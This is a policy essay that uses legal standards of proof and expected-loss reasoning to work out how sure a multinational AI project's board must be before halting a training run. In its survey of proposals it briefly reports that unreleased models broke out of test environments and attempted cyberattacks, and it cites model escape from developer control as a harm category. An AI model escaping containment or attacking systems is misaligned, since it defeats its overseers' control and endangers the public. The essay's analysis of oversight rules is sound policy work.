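# Choosing a standard of proof for halting frontier AI training from the costs of false halts and missed crossings

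## The decision to halt a training run and its two possible errors

A standard of proof for halting AI training sets how probable it must be that a model has become dangerous before its developers have to stop. It matters whenever a laboratory or a government promises in advance to halt at some level of danger, because someone must then decide whether the model has reached that level. This decision is especially difficult in a joint project, where several states run a frontier AI laboratory under a common charter ("frontier" models are the most capable of their day). Member states with different interests may disagree about the same test results, and no court or government has authority over them to settle the dispute.

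Suppose that five states run such a project. Their charter requires a halt once a model can guide a person without scientific training through making a biological weapon. Two months into a training run, the project's evaluators, the staff who test models for dangerous abilities, give an intermediate version of the model a set of laboratory-planning problems, and it solves most of them. The evaluators conclude that the model has reached the level named in the charter. The developers disagree, pointing out that many of the problems closely resemble published work in the training data, and that a good written answer is far from useful help to a novice in a laboratory. Both groups are competent and honest. The evaluators put the chance of a crossing at about 60%, the developers at 15%. The run is still going, and the project's governing board has to vote on whether to halt it.

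The capability threshold is the level of ability named in the charter. A crossing occurs when a model reaches this threshold, whether or not anyone detects it. The board can vote to halt or continue, and a crossing either has or has not occurred, so the vote has four possible outcomes.

| | A crossing has occurred | No crossing has occurred |
|---|---|---|
| **The project halts** | Correct halt | False halt |
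| **The project continues** | Missed crossing | Correct continuation |

The board decides whether to halt the run without knowing whether the model has crossed the threshold. It has only the test results and two groups of experts who interpret them differently.

A false halt, or false positive, wastes computing time, delays whatever good the model would have done, and may let a rival outside the project move ahead. After a missed crossing, or false negative, the project continues to train, and may soon use, a model with the ability its founders had agreed to stop at. This need not lead to disaster, since other safeguards may hold. A correct halt takes about as much time and money as a false one, but it keeps the project from continuing past the agreed limit.

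### Threshold, standard, burden and expected loss

The capability threshold sets how capable a model must be to trigger a halt, and the standard of proof sets how sure the board must be that the model has reached that threshold. Arguments about halting often confuse the two, but drafters can change either without changing the other. A charter could require a halt on slight suspicion of a very dangerous ability, or only on near certainty of a modest one. Adjusting one can partly substitute for adjusting the other. For example, drafters who fear that firm evidence will come too late can set the threshold well below the ability that worries them and require firm evidence that the model has reached that lower level.

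The burden of proof determines which side loses if the standard is not met. Suppose the board puts the probability of a crossing at 40%. If the evaluators must show that a crossing is more likely than not, they have failed and the run continues. If instead the developers must show with 90% confidence that no crossing has occurred, they have also failed, because the board puts that probability at only 60%, and the run stops. The evidence and the board's opinion of it are the same in both cases, and the outcomes differ only because the charters do.

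Before it knows whether the model has crossed the threshold, a board can compare halting with continuing by calculating the expected loss of each choice, which is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a needless halt would cost the project $300 million and the board thinks there is a 70% chance that a halt would be needless. The expected loss from halting is then $210 million. If a missed crossing would cost $500 million, a 30% chance of one makes the expected loss from continuing $150 million, so continuing is the better choice. If a missed crossing would cost $5 billion, the expected loss from continuing is $1.5 billion and the board should halt, even though it still thinks the model is probably below the threshold. The right decision therefore depends on the costs as well as the evidence, and a charter that mentions only the evidence leaves the weighing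 of costs to whichever members are voting.

### Why some standard is unavoidable

A board that declines to rule until the science is clearer still applies a standard of proof, because the run must either continue or stop in the meantime. If the charter has no rule for doubtful cases and the run continues, the project has in effect adopted a standard for halting so demanding that no disputed evidence can meet it. If the run stops, the effective standard is very low, since raising a dispute is enough to halt it. Ordering more tests is often sensible, but it leaves open whether the run should continue during the weeks the tests take.

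The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a framework for testing models before release that has this feature. The framework requires evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the center cannot block a release, and a developer may go ahead if the center misses its deadline. A release can therefore proceed whether the center is satisfied with the model or too overworked to finish evaluating it. The institute concluded that the requirement would constrain developers only in proportion to the center's capacity.

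A voting rule can also set a standard of proof without stating it. If a halt needs the consent of all five states, the effective standard is whatever the most reluctant government privately requires. If any one state can order a halt, the most nervous government sets the standard. Under majority rule, two members who agree that the probability of a crossing is 40% may still vote on opposite sides because they disagree about how high it must be to justify a halt. Leaving the standard out of the charter therefore makes it harder to find out and more likely to change when the membership changes.

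The board could also choose a measure between halting and continuing, such as slowing the run, restricting access to the model, or pausing for two weeks. These measures are often better than either extreme, but the board would be choosing them under the same doubt, and each has a downside if the worry proves groundless. Someone still has to decide how much worry justifies each one.

### What current proposals say about proof

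No international agreement to halt AI training is in force, but the idea is no longer fringe. After several incidents in which unreleased models broke out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for a slower pace at the frontier within days of one another, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years. These proposals cover in some detail what should trigger a halt and who should order it, but they are much vaguer about how sure that person must be, and some are designed to avoid the question.

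One way to avoid it is to prohibit something that inspectors can count. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a global moratorium on dangerous AI development by capping computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a later draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), works out the idea in detail. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs alone. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly four times the upper limit. An inspector with access to the chips can check how much computation a run used without judging whether the model is dangerous.

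Scher and colleagues justify setting the limits low on the grounds that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and that limits set too high could be ruinous. This argument already weighs the consequences of the two errors, but it does so once, when the limits are drafted, rather than for each model. As a result, a limit on computing stops harmless runs along with dangerous ones. It also becomes less effective over time, since by their figures the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. They therefore add restrictions on research and allow the parties to revise the limits.

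Judgments at those points are again uncertain. Whether a line of research would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) is as open to dispute as anything in the imagined laboratory, and the draft includes a dispute process partly to prevent parties from taking unnecessary "Protective Actions" against one another. The conditions for lifting the ban are also matters of degree. They may include a years-long record of success in alignment research (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) and an established consensus that its methods work. Scher and colleagues leave the length of the record and the breadth of the consensus to negotiation.

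Other proposals tie the halt to what a model can do, as the charter of the imagined project does. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing. A developer whose model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities would pause some of its research, other developers would pause related work, and all would resume only after meeting safety conditions. Because a failed test triggers the pause, whoever sets the pass mark also decides how much evidence is enough, usually without saying so. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) is closer to the case of a joint project. It calls for defined risk thresholds beyond which development must halt, emergency pauses that either technical staff or leadership can start, and a board of technical experts with binding authority over the training of new models. It also calls for checkpoints at which the project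 must make an affirmative case for safety before going on, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. In the dispute over the biological-weapons tests, the evaluators could stop the run at once and the board would then rule, but its members would still need to know how sure they had to be.

The livelier debate in late 2026 is about the powers of national governments. In June, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a model's deployment when outside assessments showed unacceptable risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). By November he had extended the proposal to training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", but he would let the government block commercial releases and internal training runs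 that present an "unacceptable risk to the public". His proposal includes a well-defined administrative process to guard against arbitrary or secret decisions.

The phrase doesn't set a degree of proof. One official could find a 1% chance of catastrophe unacceptable while another waited until catastrophe was more likely than not, and both would be applying the words correctly. A good process specifies who decides, on what record and with what appeal, but it can do so without resolving this disagreement. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic put off a training run to improve security and alignment. A company acting alone can choose what level of worry is enough to act on, but a government that overrides a company, or a joint project that overrides one of its members, has to justify itself to somebody who disagrees.

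Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He argues that contested judgment calls about blocking seem unavoidable given the current science of risk assessment. He still supports the power to block, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. He prefers a policy that relies less on this power: pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown (he links to MIRI's draft as one model), and capping the computing power used for AI research.

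Lifland is surely right that judgment will remain, but the standard of proof need not remain open. Jurors make contested judgment calls too, and the judge still tells them how sure they have to be.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, and the government would bear the burden of proof. The reported terms are less clear about the standard of proof.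 The dollar and casualty figures measure the size of a harm, and "imminent" describes how soon it would occur. "Foreseeable" comes closest to a probability, but a harm can be foreseeable whether its probability is 5% or 95%.

Hashim (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would also decide every question "without deference" to the department or independent evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. A judge who kept to the text would weigh the harm of a false halt but could ignore the harm of a missed crossing.

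Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered critics who thought the burden on Commerce too heavy. He argued that the power to halt a model is open to abuse and that courts should apply "a meaningful standard", though not one so high that the government could never use the power when it was needed (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Most standards between zero and certainty fit that description. Cimino compared the power to urgent orders in occupational safety and chemical regulation. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, rejected the comparison because those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo. He noted that even in workplace safety, the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He would have the government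 block the model first and argue afterwards, with a quick challenge in court. In effect, that sets a low standard for stopping the model and a higher one for keeping it stopped.

The US government has already done something close to blocking a model, without an accompanying law. Earlier in 2026, the White House used export control rules to order Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Mythos and Fable 5 models, and the company withdrew them from everyone to avoid breaking the order, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The administration has since moved to what Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described as a de facto licensing system for AI models. As of mid-October it had not published the framework, so outsiders could not look up what evidence would be enough to stop a model.

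## Legal standards of proof expressed as probabilities

The drafters of a charter would naturally borrow the terms lawyers use for how sure a judge or jury must be of a disputed fact. American law is a convenient source because it has several named standards, which are stricter when a mistake is more serious, and because researchers have repeatedly asked judges and jurors to put numbers on them.

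### Five standards and where courts use them

*Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), an article in *Judicature*, describes where each standard applies. The lowest is reasonable suspicion, which a police officer needs to stop someone briefly or pat them down for weapons, and the officer must be able to point to facts that support it. An arrest, a search or a warrant requires probable cause, meaning a reasonable ground to believe that a person has committed a crime or that a search will turn up evidence of one. Despite its name, probable cause does not require guilt to be more likely than not.

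Courts decide most civil lawsuits on the preponderance of the evidence, which British courts call the balance of probabilities. A claimant meets this standard by showing that the claim is more likely true than false. Clear and convincing evidence is a stricter standard for civil cases in which someone stands to lose more than money. Courts require it, for example, to end a parent's rights over a child and, since *Addington v. Texas* (1979), to commit a person to a psychiatric hospital. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Under the standard jury instruction in Washington, D.C., jurors must be "firmly convinced" of guilt to convict, but they don't need mathematical certainty.

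Reasonable suspicion and probable cause justify provisional steps, whereas courts usually use the other three standards to decide a case. A two-week pause resembles a police stop, while permanently ending a training run is closer to a verdict, so a charter could reasonably set a different standard for each.

A halt also resembles pretrial detention, in which a court holds people partly to prevent harm they might do. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) notes that detention standards vary by jurisdiction, that courts often state them without an explicit probability, and that there is no consensus on how likely a future crime must be to justify detention.

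### What judges and jurors take the words to mean

*Legal Standards By The Numbers* surveyed 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, at training conferences between 2007 and 2012. The judges expressed each standard as a percentage, in steps of five points. McCauliff (1982), in *Burdens of Proof*, had sent similar questions to all federal judges, and between 164 and 175 of them gave a figure for each of the five standards.

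| Standard | Mean, 124 judges (2007–2012) | Standard deviation | Mean, federal judges (McCauliff) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | 42.1% | 22.5 | 29.6% |
| Probable cause | 49.7% | 16.6 | 44.5% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 54.4% | 5.4 | 55.3% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 73.4% | 10.6 | 75.0% |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 90.1% | 7.0 | 90.3% |

The averages for the three trial standards barely differ between the two surveys, although the surveys were about 30 years apart and neither used a random sample. The standard deviation, which measures the spread of answers around the mean, varies much more. For reasonable suspicion, the range within one standard deviation of the mean is about 20% to 65%, so some judges would demand more certainty for a brief police stop than others would for deciding a lawsuit. The judges agreed most closely about preponderance, the only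 standard whose definition contains a number (more than half). Its mean is a little above 50% partly because a judge who meant "just over half" had to choose between 50% and 55%.

Laypeople and judges interpret even the preponderance standard differently. *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (Simon and Mahan, 1971) compared about 400 judges with 69 people on jury duty in Illinois and 88 sociology students, using a scale from zero to ten. For reasonable doubt, the averages were 8.9 for judges, 7.9 for jurors and 8.9 for students. For preponderance, they were 6.1, 7.7 and 7.6, so the jurors saw almost no difference between the civil standard and the criminal one.

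This gap could change the result of a vote in the imagined joint project, where the evaluators put the chance of a crossing at 60%. In Simon and Mahan's data, 77% of the judges thought a probability of 60% or less was enough for a preponderance, but only 19% of the jurors did. If the charter required a "preponderance of the evidence" for a halt and the board accepted the evaluators' estimate, a board of judges would probably halt the run, and a board of laypeople would probably continue it.

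Judges on the same court can disagree too. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Judge Jack Weinstein polled the ten judges of the federal district court for eastern New York. Nine of them gave a probability for proof beyond a reasonable doubt, ranging from 76% to 95% (reprinted in McCauliff). Two of the nine would have convicted a defendant who was 80% likely to be guilty. One judge put "clear, unequivocal and convincing" evidence at 90% and proof beyond a reasonable doubt at 85%, although the law treats the latter as the higher standard.

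These surveys asked people to interpret a phrase in the abstract, so a judge who answers 90% may well convict at 80% in a real trial. The surveys are still useful to drafters, who need to know how differently people will read their wording.

### Why a charter should use a number

In 1985 the psychologists Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton tested whether the wording of a standard changes verdicts. They gave mock jurors the same facts and varied only the instructions. Some jurors read the usual legal definition of one of the three trial standards, and others read a numerical version that set the required certainty at 51%, 71% or 91%. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2019) reproduces the share of verdicts against the defendant.

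| Standard | Legal definition | Numerical definition |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance (51%) | 31% | 66% |
| Clear and convincing (71%) | 38% | 52% |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt (91%) | 43% | 31% |

A stricter standard should produce fewer verdicts against the defendant, and it did when the instructions were numerical. With the legal definitions, the share of verdicts against the defendant rose slightly as the standard became stricter, but the differences were not statistically significant, so the safest reading is that the wording had no effect.

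It is less clear whether a charter should give a legal phrase alongside the number. When Kagehiro and Stanton combined the two in another experiment, the jurors again failed to apply the standards in the right order. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions* (1990), a later review by Kagehiro, reports that combined definitions did work. Support for using the number alone is more consistent. A charter that says "the board shall halt the run if it puts the probability of a crossing at 30% or more" gains little from adding "that is, on reasonable suspicion", and the phrase might lead some members to apply their own idea of suspicion instead of the 30% threshold.

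It is easier to respond to a number in the right direction than to apply it accurately. Pi and colleagues accept that jurors who hear "80%" might in practice convict at 72%, and suggest raising the stated figure if the bias is consistent. A board has a simpler remedy, because its charter can require each member to write down a probability and set a fixed rule for combining the estimates, with the result deciding the vote.

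Asking people to estimate a probability first may affect their verdict. Half of Simon and Mahan's participants estimated the likelihood of guilt before giving a verdict, and the other half gave a verdict first. Before deliberation, 38% of the jurors who started with an estimate voted guilty, compared with 51% of the others. Among students, the figures were 9% and 20%. The juror groups had only 32 and 37 people, so the difference may be due to chance. If the effect is real, estimating the probability first would protect defendants in court, but it would also make a board less ready to find that a model has crossed the threshold.

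Low standards most need to be stated as numbers, because no familiar legal term has a settled meaning between 1% and 10%. Respondents put even "reasonable suspicion" at 30% on average in one survey and 42% in the other. If the five member states wanted to halt training whenever the chance of a crossing reached 5%, but wrote "reasonable suspicion", most judges would take them to mean a probability several times higher. A new phrase such as "credible possibility" would have no established meaning.

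Defining a new phrase in an annex may not be enough either. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defined "very likely" as a probability above 90%, but according to *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, the 556 people in a later study typically took the phrase to mean between 65% and 75%. If the members want a low standard, they will have to write the percentage into the rule. Whether they should set a low standard depends on how the cost of a false halt compares with the cost of a missed crossing, since every percentage implies a ratio between the two.

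### Members from different legal systems

The five standards belong to the common law, the legal tradition of England, the United States and most other English-speaking countries. Continental Europe follows the civil-law tradition, which has a single standard of "full conviction" for both criminal and non-criminal cases (Schweizer, 2013, *The civil standard of proof*). The French term is *intime conviction*, meaning the judge's inner, personal certainty.

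American and French standards of proof differ little in practice in criminal cases. Pi and colleagues note that the French Ministry of Justice translates its standard into English as "beyond reasonable doubt". In contract disputes, the official standards differ widely. An American court finds for the claimant if the claim is 51% likely to be true, while a French judge has to be convinced. *Preponderance of the evidence versus intime conviction* describes American proof as objective and close to science, and continental proof as a holistic judgment for which the judge takes personal responsibility.

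Suppose the charter says only that a crossing must be "established". An American member who thought a crossing 60% likely might reason that a halt punishes nobody, apply the ordinary civil standard and vote to halt. A French member with the same estimate might vote to continue, because 60% falls short of conviction. Each would be following the normal practice of their own courts.

The better tradition for drafters to follow depends on their aims. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error*, an economic model of the common-law and continental systems, finds that rules like those of the common law work best when the main aim is to give people good incentives, and that continental features become preferable as avoiding judicial error matters more. Members might also bring other traditions. Rosendahl's *A World of Doubt* compares the criminal standards of the common law with those of Islamic and East Asian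 law. A percentage means the same thing in every member's language, but a lawyer who thinks of proof as personal conviction may object to using one.

### Objections to numerical standards

Many American judges object as well. More than 90% of those in Simon and Mahan's survey rejected a proposal to base verdicts on jurors' probability estimates. A Nevada trial judge told a jury that reasonable doubt was about seven and a half on a scale of ten. In *McCullough v. State* (1983), the state's supreme court reversed the conviction and called reasonable doubt "inherently qualitative", as *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) recounts.

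Courts do not always avoid numbers, though. In 2004 an appeals court in Washington, D.C. overturned a robbery finding that depended on one eyewitness, who had rated her certainty as "seven or eight" out of ten. The majority cited Simon and Mahan's figures to show that her rating was too low. The dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold".

Laurence Tribe, a constitutional scholar, made the best-known case against numerical standards of proof in 1971. He argued partly that a court that tells jurors to convict at 95% admits that it will knowingly punish some innocent people, and he feared that jurors who heard this would settle for less certainty than they should. Most of this argument does not apply to halting training, because a halt does not convict anyone. Some of it still applies, because a charter that requires a halt at 10% also makes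 it public that members will keep training at 9%, which few ministers would want to defend. But a charter with no number allows at least as much risk and makes it harder for anyone to object.

Tribe also worried that figures would overwhelm evidence that nobody can quantify. A board deciding whether to halt training could easily make this mistake, because test scores come as percentages and a biologist's doubt that a written plan would help a novice does not. Pi and colleagues reply that such errors come from handling statistics badly and that experts can correct them. For example, an expert who reports that a test is 99% accurate can also explain that a positive result does not make guilt 99% probable. A board with its own technical staff should manage this better than a jury. The number in the charter only sets how sure the board must be after weighing all the evidence, including the biologist's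 doubt.

In *United States v. Hall* (1988), Judge Richard Posner accepted that numerical probabilities are useful in investment, gambling and scientific research, but thought they were unlikely to help a jury. A halt decision is more like those activities than like a jury trial. Specialists produce the evidence, large sums are at stake, and the board faces the same question at every checkpoint. The board can sometimes learn from later tests whether its earlier estimates were too high or too low, which a jury almost never can.

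A numerical cut-off can also look arbitrary. Ross (2024), in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, considers the complaint that a defendant should not go to prison at a 95% probability of guilt but go free at 94%. He answers that any standard has a sharp boundary somewhere, and a number only makes it visible. No board deciding on a halt can tell a 19% chance from a 21% chance. But if the board has chosen its cut-off well, halting and continuing have nearly the same expected loss close to it, so landing on the wrong side by a point or two adds little expected loss.

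Under Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo's theory of relative plausibility, judges and jurors compare the two sides' explanations and ask whether one is sufficiently better than the other. They judge each explanation by how well it fits together, how much of the evidence it covers and how many unlikely assumptions it needs. Allen and Pardo reject the idea that legal proof means passing a probability threshold. Lazic (2026), in *Relative plausibility versus probabilism*, replies that the two approaches are compatible, because anyone who makes such comparisons consistently is in effect using posterior odds (the probability of one explanation divided by the probability of the other, given the evidence). Institutions then choose how high the odds must be.

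Lazic's reply is convincing as an account of trials, but a board should be careful about copying the method. Suppose the board sees three explanations for the model's good results on the laboratory-planning problems. It gives a 40% chance that the model has crossed the threshold, a 35% chance that it memorised published solutions, and a 25% chance that its plans are sound but of no use to a novice. A crossing is then the most plausible explanation, but still less likely than not. The loss from continuing depends on whether the model has crossed the threshold, regardless of how many harmless explanations there are. The board therefore needs to weigh the probability of a crossing against the combined probability of the alternatives.

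A similar problem arises when a capability threshold has several parts. Suppose the charter requires a halt if the model's plans would work and a novice could follow them, and the board puts the probability of each at 70%. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 49%. In a civil trial the claimant could still win, because each part passes 50%. Lazic defends this result by multiplying the odds for the two parts, which gives about 5.4 to 1 in the claimant's favour. But these odds are for both parts being true against both being false, and they leave out the 42% chance that only one is true. A charter can avoid the problem by applying its percentage to the crossing as a whole.

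Philosophers have also asked whether statistics alone can ever prove a case. In one example that Ross discusses, 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only 300 have paid. The organisers sue one spectator, John, with no other evidence about him. He is 70% likely to be a gatecrasher, which satisfies the civil standard, yet many people feel that a court should not hold him liable. In another example, 99 of 100 prisoners attack a guard, and nobody can tell which one took no part. Some philosophers conclude that proof requires more than a high probability. One suggestion is that a court should convict only on evidence that would have been different if the defendant had been innocent.

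A joint project could easily have this kind of evidence. For example, seven of the last ten models trained at a certain scale might have crossed the threshold, while the evaluators have not yet tested the newest one. Halting training on the basis of that record seems less unfair than holding John liable because of what other people did, since a halt does not accuse the model or its developers of anything. Ross argues that the unfairness objection is weaker even in court when the defendant is a company and rejecting statistics would leave its victims with nothing. British courts accepted statistical evidence against employers who had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, because no worker could prove whose fibres had caused the illness. If the board ignored the record of similar models, the public would bear the risk until the tests were done.

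One version of the objection does apply to halts. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher point out that if John will be liable whether or not he buys a ticket, he has no legal reason to buy one. Similarly, developers who expect a halt solely because of the size of their training run have less reason to remove dangerous material from the data. The board should count the record of earlier models as evidence, but let tests of the new model raise or lower the probability.

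## Deriving the standard with the lowest expected loss

Drafters who write a percentage into the charter can choose the one that minimizes expected loss. They can calculate it from two quantities: F, the loss from a false halt, and M, the net loss from a missed crossing compared with having halted correctly.

### The halting rule

Let p be the board's probability that a crossing has occurred. Halting is a mistake only if there has been no crossing, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected loss from halting is (1 − p)F. Continuing is a mistake only if there has been one, so the expected loss from continuing is pM. The board should halt when continuing has the higher expected loss:

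pM > (1 − p)F

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives:

pM > F − pF

Adding pF to both sides gives:

p(F + M) > F

Dividing by F + M gives:

p > F/(F + M)

The fraction on the right is the halting probability, p*. If the loss from a missed crossing is four times the loss from a false halt, p* is 1/5, or 20%. At 20%, halting and continuing have the same expected loss (0.8 × 1 for halting and 0.2 × 4 for continuing), so the board can do either, and above 20% it should halt.

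The standard p* depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. A member who argues for a low standard because "the stakes are enormous" therefore has to show that a missed crossing would be far worse than a false halt. If both would be ruinous, the project may need the same standard as one where both costs are small.

John Kaplan derived this rule for trials in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968), and Alan Cullison reached it independently a year later. In a criminal case, p is the probability of guilt, F the harm of convicting an innocent person and M the harm of acquitting a guilty one. William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Ligertwood, in *The Uncertainty of Proof*, applies Kaplan's formula to that ratio. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the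 jury should convict when p is above 10/11, or about 91%. If the two are equally bad, it should convict when p is above 50%. A British law reform committee wrote in 1972 that convicting the guilty is as much in the public interest as acquitting the innocent, which by Kaplan's formula would lower the criminal standard to the civil one.

Few lawyers would accept a criminal standard below 50%, and *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) offers a reason. In Günther's model, the judge aims only to see that people get what they deserve and to avoid undeserved punishment. A false conviction fails both aims and a false acquittal fails only the first, so a false conviction is always worse and p* is always above 50%. On Günther's illustrative scale, a false conviction for murder is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, which gives a p* of 91%, and a false conviction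 for shoplifting is about 1.35 times as bad, which gives 57%.

Günther gets this result by leaving out the protection the public gains from imprisoning dangerous people. The whole purpose of a halt is protection of that kind, so the argument doesn't set a minimum standard of proof for a charter. Depending on the costs, p* for a halt can lie anywhere between 0 and 100%.

### Gross and net costs

It is easier to choose the wrong values for F and M than to get the algebra wrong. Page (1983), in *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation*, shows this with an imaginary lawsuit. A woman takes an anti-nausea drug during pregnancy, her child is born without arms, and she sues the manufacturer for $1 million. Nobody knows for certain whether the drug was responsible. If the court considers only the two parties, its possible errors look equally costly, because either one leaves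 the wronged party $1 million worse off. Page suspects this reasoning led Richard Posner and others to believe that the two errors in civil cases usually cost about the same.

But the $1 million only moves between the parties, and the injury has already happened. The court can now influence only whether manufacturers keep making drugs with similar benefits and similar evidence against them. Page supposes that 10 million women take the drug and that each values the relief at $30 more than it costs to supply, a total benefit of $300 million. If the drug does cause birth defects, it injures about 1,000 children, a total harm of $1 billion at $1 million each. A verdict against the manufacturer gives up the $300 million benefit but avoids an expected harm of p × $1 billion, where p is the probability that the drug causes birth defects. Withdrawing the drug is therefore the better policy when p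 is above 30%. A court that put the probability at 45% should find the manufacturer liable even though it thought the drug was probably safe.

In Kaplan's terms, wrongly withdrawing the drug costs $300 million. Wrongly leaving it on the market costs $700 million, which is the $1 billion in harm minus the $300 million in relief that the women still get. The formula then gives 300/(300 + 700), or 30% again. Entering the full $1 billion as M would give 300/1,300, or 23%, which is too low.

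A training halt has the same structure. Let H be the cost of a halt, which the project pays whether or not the halt was needed, and let D be the harm that a halt averts if a crossing has occurred. Taking a correct continuation as zero, the four possible losses are:

| | A crossing has occurred | No crossing has occurred |
|---|---|---|
| **The project halts** | H | H |
| **The project continues** | D | 0 |

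A false halt costs H more than a correct continuation, so F = H. A missed crossing costs D − H more than a correct halt, so M = D − H. Therefore F + M = D, and the halting probability is H/D, the cost of the halt as a share of the harm it would avert.

When the harm is much larger than the cost of halting, confusing gross with net costs barely changes the standard. If a halt costs $300 million and would avert $5 billion, the right standard is 6%, and entering the gross figure as M gives 5.7%. If the halt would avert only $500 million, the right standard is 60%, but the same mistake gives 37.5%, and the board could easily stop a run it should continue.

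If H is greater than D, the fraction exceeds 100% and no evidence can justify a halt. Page makes the equivalent point about drugs in a footnote: if a drug's benefits outweigh the injuries, a court minimizing costs should let it stay on sale even when it is certain that the drug causes birth defects. This conclusion depends entirely on having counted the injuries properly. Drafters of rules for a joint project could easily confuse doubts about whether crossing a threshold justifies a halt with doubts about whether it has been crossed. States that agree to halt at some capability threshold have already judged that crossing it does more harm than halting would. If they later decide that this judgment was wrong, they should raise the threshold rather than demand stronger proof of a crossing, because stronger proof would not resolve a disagreement about harm.

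D should also include only harm that the halt would prevent. If a rival outside the project will release a model with the same dangerous ability in two months whatever the board does, much of the harm will happen anyway, and the board should count only what its own model would add. That makes D smaller and the standard of proof for a halt higher.

### What each cost ratio implies

The table gives the halting probability for six ratios of the cost of a false halt to the cost of a missed crossing, ranging from 1/1,000 to 10.

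| Cost ratio (F:M) | Halting probability (p*) |
|---|---|
| 1:1000 | about 0.1% |
| 1:100 | about 1% |
| 1:10 | about 9% |
| 1:1 | 50% |
| 3:1 | 75% |
| 10:1 | about 91% |

At the top of the table, p* is almost the same as F divided by M, so a tenfold disagreement about the cost of a missed crossing becomes a tenfold disagreement about the standard. If members cannot settle whether the ratio is 1:100 or 1:1000, they cannot settle whether to halt at 1% or at 0.1%. That is a large practical difference, because a board would find it far easier to rule out a 1% chance of a crossing than a 0.1% chance. Near the middle of the table, the standard changes proportionally less than the cost ratio does. Moving from 1:1 to 1:2 lowers the standard from 50% to 33%.

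The formula also works in reverse. Anyone who adopts a standard of p* is acting as if F/M were equal to p*/(1 − p*). The average answers of the 124 judges in *Legal Standards By The Numbers* are right for the following costs:

| Standard | Judges' mean | Cost of a false halt, relative to a missed crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | 54.4% | 1.2 times |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 73.4% | 2.8 times |
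| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 90.1% | 9.1 times |

The last figure is close to Blackstone's ratio of ten to one. A charter that borrowed "clear and convincing evidence" because it sounded serious enough would set the loss from a needless halt at nearly three times the loss from a missed crossing, possibly without any of the five governments having said they believed that.

If a false halt causes a smaller loss than a missed crossing (F < M), p* is below 50%, and all three standards are too strict because they are above 50%. If F is 90% of M, p* is about 47% and preponderance is nearly right. If F is 10% of M, p* is about 9%, and a board that required a preponderance would let the run continue at every probability between 9% and 54%, even though halting would have the lower expected loss throughout that range.

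Even reasonable suspicion, the standard police must meet to stop someone in the street, is too demanding if a missed crossing is ten times as bad as a false halt. The same judges put that standard at 42.1%, which minimizes expected loss when a missed crossing is only 1.4 times as bad. McCauliff's federal judges put it at 29.6%, which does so when a missed crossing is 2.4 times as bad.

### The same evidence under opposite costs

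A hypothetical board has heard both groups of experts on the biological-weapons tests and puts the probability of a crossing at 40%. The table below gives its expected losses, counting the less harmful of the two errors as a loss of one unit.

| Cost ratio (F:M) | Expected loss from halting | Expected loss from continuing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:10 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | Halt |
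| 1:1 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | Continue |
| 10:1 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | Continue |

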